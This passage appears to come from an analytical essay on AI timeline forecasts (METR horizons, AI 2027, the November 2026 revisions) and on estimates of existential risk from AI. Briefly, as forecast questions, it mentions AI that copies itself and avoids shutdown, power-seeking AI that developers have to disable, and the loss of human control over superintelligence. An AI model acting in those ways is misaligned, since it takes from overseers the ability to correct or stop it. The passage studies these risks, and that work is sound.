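Her forecast may be hard to score, because METR's tasks became too easy. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted a different index of AI capability into a time horizon and got 87 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Starting from that estimate would bring the one-year threshold forward from September 2028 to November 2027. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and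 colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measuring AI systems is still getting harder.

The new tasks also show where the trend may not apply. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remains exponential on some tasks, but that models are weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six leading models, given real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, met the group's standard for its own employees.

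Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Closing a gap of that size takes a little over five doublings, or nearly two years at the faster rate. Naam adds that between June and October OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation, which would make the delay longer. But four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and a company's own projects may grow more ambitious as its models improve.

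Forecasts from other trends lack the same input. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies, which it put at about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue reaches $1 trillion in autumn 2028 and $100 trillion around the end of 2031, but the model's developers say it's unclear what revenue would count as the arrival of human-level AI.

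### Modelling the causes of progress

The AI Futures Project tries to account for the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which a trend line leaves out. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how companies might automate coding early in 2027 and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can fall after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, so readers who took 2027 as the even-odds date misunderstood the forecast.

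The scenario came with a simulation of when a superhuman coder would arrive. One version extended the trend in METR's time horizons to a threshold, added a speed-up from AI's help with research, and drew many random values for each input to produce a range of dates. It gave large weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One of its main objections concerns the mathematics of that curve. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take

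T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T months

so the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date, even without any help from AI. If T is 4.5 months, this happens after 45 months, whatever the threshold.

The measured starting point then has surprisingly little influence on the forecast. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the curve reaches a threshold of 2,000 hours in about 34 months. If it starts at one second, 900 times lower, the curve reaches the threshold in about 41 months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the lower start would delay the date by 44 months instead of seven. The forecast thus depends mainly on the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter, and much less on METR's measurements than it appears to.

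Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data badly, and that drawing random inputs thousands of times can't account for doubt about the curve's shape. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, accepted several criticisms and revised the model, but he and his colleagues kept superexponential growth as a serious possibility. AI that can do anything people can do, however long it takes them, has no finite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate always stays finite. Going from one-year to two-year tasks also plausibly requires fewer new skills than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

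This is a good reason to think growth will eventually exceed any fixed exponential if AI reaches that level. But it gives little basis for estimating when the acceleration will start or for assuming that each doubling will take 10% less time. Even when a model correctly includes a cause, the date it produces can depend on a guess about how strong that cause is.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Later data raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's year of rapid progress would fall somewhere between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. They graded their own work, but the predictions were specific enough for others to check.

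The AI Futures Project has since replaced the simulation with a new model and revises its forecasts every few months. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other changes, he reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year. In the simple extrapolation above, that change alone makes the date seven to ten months earlier, even though it reflects no new measurement of AI.

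By August, the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. This measure is closer to the event being forecast, but it relies partly on programmers' own estimates, and forecasters still have to decide how large a speed-up counts as full automation.

### The revisions of November 2026

A much larger change followed on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance that it would come before 2029. The group also put the probability of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In the same month, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW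 reported.

Lifland and colleagues relied most on a report that METR had published five days earlier. After eleven weeks of studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees, METR staff concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on an index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that METR guessed AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

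Multiplying the extra progress by 80% gives AI's contribution:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used, an overall pace 1.7 times as fast because of AI. In their August forecasts, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance even under the most aggressive model. They calculate that the acceleration is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although measured capabilities had earlier lagged behind that scenario.

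They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Trend in AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each gain in capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
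| Trend in employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since several methods use the same data from Anthropic and all of them extend very recent trends. The first method applies Bayes' rule inside a model that has just failed a test, keeping only the few simulated futures that fit the new evidence. If the model missed the speed-up because its structure was wrong, the remaining simulations may also be wrong about what happens next. When they also had to match a smaller speed-up in May, the method gave later dates. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

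### Do the revisions show learning or guesswork?

Coherence can require a large revision. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% credence to a model under which a certain speed-up has a 4% chance, and 10% to a rival model under which it has a 50% chance. If the speed-up then happens, her odds on the rival become 0.10 × 0.50 to 0.90 × 0.04, and her credence in it rises from 10% to 58%. A forecaster who barely changed her credences after such a surprise would be harder to trust than one who changed them a lot.

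The change in evidence can also be smaller than headlines suggest. If someone raised her credence in a superhuman AI researcher before 2028 from 30% to 60%, her odds would go from 3:7 to 3:2, which requires a likelihood ratio of only 3.5. When most of a forecast's probability falls within a few years, fairly ordinary evidence can move its median by a year.

But the 80% is an informed guess, because nobody observed a 1.7-fold speed-up directly. Across METR's alternative analyses, the pace increased by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9. The factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which lowers AI's calculated contribution from 1.7 to 1.3. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

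Outsiders can't do much to check the evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to judge the evidence partly by METR's reputation, and someone who trusts METR less should use a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

The evidence also covers only part of what is being forecast, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and a superhuman AI researcher must also choose good research directions. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant independent contributions to the most important parts of training models, though researchers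 told METR they saw early signs that this might change soon. The poor results on METR's judgment tasks fit a slower forecast, but poor results on maths problems would once have supported one too.

People who followed the subject closely disagreed about how surprising the report was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only a minor update, because an Anthropic document six weeks earlier had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who tracks these trends closely, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz is right that part of the evidence was available before the report, but his claim that anyone who made a major update must have made a mistake beforehand is too strong. Events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% probability still happen about one time in 25.

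Some forecasters say in advance what would change their forecasts, which makes it easier to tell learning from guesswork. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that its author thought a fourfold productivity gain very unlikely, but would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it had happened. Others can check this statement of his forecast's resilience. By contrast, a forecaster commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* corrected an account of his own medians after looking at his numbers more carefully, and remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection. He changed his figures after thinking more about the same evidence, so the earlier ones were at least partly guesses.

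Both readings of the revisions are therefore partly right. Good evidence that AI progress has sped up justifies moving probability from later years to earlier ones. Forecasts of a particular year are much less secure, because they still depend on how well skill at tidy tasks carries over to research and on thresholds that nobody has measured. These uncertainties can make people expect progress too late as well as too early, and the missed forecast of an olympiad gold medal was too late.

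Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. They treat this consistency as a stronger signal, though all three methods respond to the same developments. They also report that too few forecasts have resolved to check calibration, that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and that few outsiders have tested the influential models. They recommend that governments use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, and decide beforehand which observations should change their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects without human help.

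A forecast for 2027 has the advantage of an early deadline. If one person gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of that year and another gives it 20%, its arrival would favour the first forecast by 3 to 1, and its absence would favour the second by 2 to 1. However, the event depends on whether a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up AI, a choice that companies may never face. The forecast also assumes that companies don't deliberately slow down, which Lifland and colleagues are urging them to do. If they do slow down, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher, and the forecast would remain untested.

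## Probabilities of catastrophe from AI

People's probabilities for human extinction from AI differ far more than their dates for transformative AI.

### How far apart the estimates are

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 produced the most thorough set of estimates. The median AI expert gave a 3% probability to AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Estimates also varied within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Participants had four months to argue and could earn bonuses for persuasive reasoning, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that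 neither side materially changed the other's views.

Answers also depend on how the question is asked. The organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of extinction from AI was 2%. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median dropped to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People asked for a percentage think of numbers from 1 to 99, but the lightning example makes them think of tiny probabilities.

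In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute staff member guessed that the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 600.

Some individuals give much higher figures. In January 2026, a researcher who works on how humanity might gradually lose power to AI wrote that complete disempowerment and extinction "could be more likely than not", in an essay in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if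 they build it "without more robust alignment", and says most people could then die, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His statement is conditional, so he could still think the overall probability is low if he expects better alignment to come first.

These people aren't all forecasting the same event. Some use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They also don't all mean the same thing by a percentage. Axios reports that 10% can be shorthand inside an AI lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, though almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Lohn recommends asking for belief and plausibility separately, which would show how much of such a 10% is ignorance.

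### Eight weeks of argument between two camps

In April and May 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned side had eleven domain experts, whom the researchers found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, participants on both sides read background material, argued online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

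They forecast "existential catastrophe", which here meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these medians:

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
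| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two sides hardly converged. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well, since each side could summarise the other's arguments.

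The sides agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. Dividing the medians gives a rough probability of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives, about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants thought of the many large mammals that died out on most continents when humans arrived, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

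The researchers also asked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress were weak cruxes. A more informative question for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds.

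Researchers selected the study's 22 participants for their disagreement, so the group can't represent experts in general. Because all nine superforecasters were on the sceptical side, nobody can tell whether their training or their prior views made the difference. But the study shows that effort and good faith may not be enough to bring people's estimates of AI risk together.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

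Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. Their objection is to governments using such probabilities of AI extinction, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Forecasters can't estimate the risk from past cases, because there is no suitable reference class.
2. They can't deduce it, because there is no reliable theory of how AI and society will develop.
3. They can't ask people to trust their judgment, because nobody can measure their skill at such forecasts.
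4. A government that imposes costly policies must be able to justify them to the people who bear the costs.
5. So governments shouldn't base costly policies on these probabilities.

People have proposed reference classes for AI catastrophe such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these provides any information about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus at the time, replied that nuclear escalation also lacks a clear reference class, yet people still have to consider how likely it is. Her reply shows that other forecasts have the same problem, but the problem can still make them unreliable.

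The collaboration suggests that the problem is closer to having too many reference classes than to having none. "Cases in which a more intelligent species arrived" and "centuries in which the world changed gradually" both include the present case but imply very different risks. More data wouldn't necessarily help. For example, titotal extrapolates the trend in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and gets a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years. If the line bent slightly downward beyond the existing data, the answer would be a thousand times smaller.

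The premise about skill is partly right. Asking forecasters the same questions can expose exaggerated small probabilities more easily than Narayanan and Kapoor thought, but forecasters who score well, even on the nearer AI questions that Hickman suggests, may not be good at forecasting extinction. The tournament also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, and those who were best at this gave lower probabilities of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this method reveals the truth only if more effort brings forecasters closer to it and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Their worry about the second condition is justified, because future participants can look up the medians from 2022.

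Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. But both groups also badly underestimated AI progress over the following three years, which could have made their risk estimates too low. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons for underestimation, arguing that the people who want restrictions have to justify them.

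### A model with four layers

Philosophers have tried to supply some of the missing theory. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), by Herman Cappelen and co-authors, describes four ways humanity might survive and treats each as a layer of protection. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity might ban the research, powerful AI might have safe goals, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. The probability of doom is therefore the probability that the first layer fails, multiplied by the probability that each later layer fails given that the earlier ones have.

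Marco Grossi's commentary on the model, *What are the odds?*, examines what happens if someone who knows nothing gives each layer a 50% chance of failing. The result is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Grossi then observes that some ways of overseeing AI require other AI systems with safe goals, so they can't work if alignment has failed. If half of the possible methods are like this, the chance that oversight fails rises to 75%, and the risk of doom rises to 9.4%. He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. If a third of the methods depend on alignment and another third on a ban, the risk is 10.4%.

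Cappelen and his co-authors could reply that their 50% for oversight already assumed that alignment had failed, so they shouldn't lower it further. But then ignorance alone can't be the reason for choosing 50%. The principle of indifference again gives an answer that depends on how someone divides the possibilities.

Unknown routes to survival have an even larger effect. Adding one layer for "anything we haven't thought of", with a 50% chance of failing, halves the original 6.25% to 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate routes, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk falls to 0.39%, which happens to be almost exactly the superforecasters' median. Someone who knows nothing can therefore get anything from 0.39% to 10.4% by listing the routes differently. Grossi concludes that nobody can sensibly put a number, or even a range, on the unknown layer, and that any probability of doom has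 to be conditional on an assumption about it.

The political forecaster Nate Silver made a well-known mistake with this kind of calculation. As titotal recounts, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2015 by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. The stages weren't independent, because a candidate who gets through the early ones is more likely to get through the later ones.

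People's reactions complicate the model further. Grossi imagines that a frightening accident leads to an attempted ban, research funding disappears, and someone builds powerful AI anyway when the methods for overseeing it are out of date. In that case an attempt at one layer, the ban, weakens another, oversight. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out a related difficulty: astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody deflects them, but AI has no such baseline because it wouldn't exist without human activity. A forecaster can still avoid some of the confusion by giving a separate probability for each of two stated policies, as with the outbreak that health officials might act to prevent.

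### Inaction also rests on a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor's most distinctive argument is that governments have a duty to justify costly policies. They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would impose a definite cost on some companies because of a speculative danger. They prefer policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible.

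Some policies are worth having on both low and high estimates of the risk, but choosing only those amounts to treating the risk as low. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A safety rule that costs $10 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert could both support it. A restriction that costs $1 trillion and halves the risk is worth having only if the probability is above 2%, so the superforecaster would reject it and the expert would accept it. A government that rejects it is acting as if the probability were below 2%, even if no official says so. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, says that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts and seldom state them.

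Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. If so, no probability of catastrophe would justify the restriction. But their claim is a forecast about AI risk too, with no better reference class than the ones they criticise. A reader asked them how they could be confident of it if forecasts are so unreliable, and whether policies should also help if the risk is high. People who bear the restrictions are owed an explanation, which is a good reason to demand more than a bare number, but so are people who would bear the risk.

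The two have since set out their expectations in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They still don't attach probabilities, but they make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like earlier technologies. They want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal and to prepare society to withstand many kinds of catastrophe. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, the claim that officials can put "speculative" risks in a separate category and give them less priority. Such a category would also need a rule for how improbable or poorly supported a risk must be to belong in it.

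### The argument that these probabilities are "non-canonical"

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor by arguing that even a perfect Bayesian couldn't settle on a number. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at about the same value given the evidence, as they do for asteroid impacts.

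The essay compares a framework to a programming language, in which some theories are short to write down and others long. A standard way to set priors is to halve a theory's prior for each extra bit of length. Suppose that theories in which AI is dangerous are 10 bits shorter than the safe ones in one framework and 10 bits longer in another. The prior odds are then 1,024 to 1 in favour of the dangerous theories in the first framework and 1,024 to 1 against them in the second. If the dangerous theories imply a 90% chance of catastrophe and the safe ones 1%, the overall probability of catastrophe is 89.9% in the first framework and 1.1% in the second.

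Evidence would normally reduce such a difference, but the author thinks it can't here. Both kinds of theory predict the same history up to the catastrophe, so each uneventful year has a likelihood ratio of about 1, as with Young's left lamp. When something notable happens, people using the two frameworks may interpret it in opposite ways. If a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws, one side may conclude that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, and the other that the warning will lead governments to act in time. Their disagreement then fluctuates instead of shrinking.

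The mathematics is sound, but the argument depends largely on whether rival theories predict the same history. The tournament gives some evidence that they do, since the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. The small effect of the best crux in the collaboration is further evidence.

However, the collaboration also found questions with likelihood ratios well away from 1. For at least half the participants on each side, the best question was at least as informative as the following examples from the Forecasting Research Institute:

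| | Before | If the event happens (20% likely) | If it doesn't | Implied likelihood ratio of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% | 5 to 1 against catastrophe |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 3.5 to 1 for catastrophe |

Three independent events as strong as the first would take the concerned person from 25% to about 0.3%, but real events of this kind are probably related, and the researchers don't know how closely. The two sides' best questions were mostly different. But the METR question affects both sides in the same direction, since finding dangerous abilities would worry the sceptics and failing to find them would reassure the concerned. It is close to the remedy the essay's author recommends, an early sign whose meaning both sides agree on in advance.

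Opposite interpretations of one event can also lead to different predictions about the next. If someone thinks discovering security flaws makes AI safer because governments will respond, others can check whether governments respond. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release, because the models were already out, but it shows how quickly evidence on such questions can appear.

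The author's claim that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't change anyone's priors is too strong, because a person who expects AI to take over soon after it surpasses humans can't also expect people to live safely beside such AI for a thousand years. The argument is much stronger for the near future, and especially for the last step, which earlier milestones may not test.

### Does the difficulty of defining catastrophe extend to extinction?

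The essay's other argument concerns definitions such as "the permanent loss of humanity's potential". A loss is permanent only if recovery never happens, and no finite period of observation can confirm that. Any program that sorts simulated futures into "doom" and "not doom" has to answer after a finite time, so it will get some futures wrong. The author proves that reducing these errors requires information that neither data nor computation can supply, and infers that people with different frameworks will calculate probabilities of different events.

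A question about extinction can have a definite answer if forecasters define extinction sensibly. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked whether the human population would fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. People might argue about the cause, but the population either falls below 5,000 by then or it doesn't. The collaboration's definition of a million-year collapse also sets a finite period, but nobody could confirm by 2100 that a collapse had lasted that long.

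Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, regards extinction as a useful concept but notes that analysts worry at least as much about similarly bad outcomes in which humanity survives. The 5,000-person definition would exclude a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of AI. Forecasters can ask about such futures separately, for instance by setting a date and specifying which decisions people would no longer control. The essay's argument about evidence still applies to extinction, however precisely anyone defines it.

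### What a stated number can still convey

Forecasters' rankings of risks may be more reliable than the probabilities they assign. When the college graduates switched from percentages to "1 in X", their median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and their median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, but AI remained about half of the total. Rankings can also differ between forecasters. The superforecasters and the philosopher Toby Ord both put AI first, but they disagreed about the order of other risks. The superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war at 0.074% and from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, while Ord rated existential risk from pathogens about 30 times as high as that from nuclear war.

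Numerical estimates also expose inconsistencies that words like "negligible" and "serious" would hide. Hickman gives an example of two people who put the probability of human extinction from AI at one in a million and at 10%. If a cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, the first person would raise their estimate to one in a thousand and the second to 10.2%. The first person thinks such an attack has a 1% chance of happening, and the second thinks 80%. The second person's numbers are coherent if they would lower their estimate to 9.2% if no attack happened. The first person's numbers are incoherent, because a 1% chance of an attack that would raise the estimate to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure.

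Stating a probability can open a worldview to challenge in the same way. The sceptics in the collaboration put the chance that powerful AI was coming at 90%, so doubt about its arrival did not explain their scepticism. Some of them also regarded even a 1% risk as high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity would die. On that view, the two sides' disagreement about the probability matters less for policy than it appears to.

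McCaslin and colleagues looked for questions that would make estimates of extinction risk from AI more informative. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions about possible events. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their probability of extinction. The researchers scored each question by how much the forecasters expected to learn from its answer, as a percentage of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction.

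| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response, by 2050? | 6.3% |
| Will AI systems take away many people's assets, votes or movement by 2030? | 3.6% |
| Will developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, at a cost of over $5 million, by 2050? | 1.6% |
| Will machines match human intelligence on a set of exams? (popular on a forecasting platform) | 0.1% |

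On average, the new questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. The exact ratio is uncertain because it rests on quick, difficult judgments by eight people. The result still suggests that forecasters have put much of their effort into questions whose answers provide little information about extinction. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about whether alignment had succeeded.

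Conditional forecasts also help by separating disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Suppose a forecaster accepts both figures and considers only these two scenarios. If she gives rapid progress a 25% chance, her overall probability should be 4%. If new evidence persuades her that rapid progress is 75% likely, she has to raise it to 8% or explain which conditional figure has changed.
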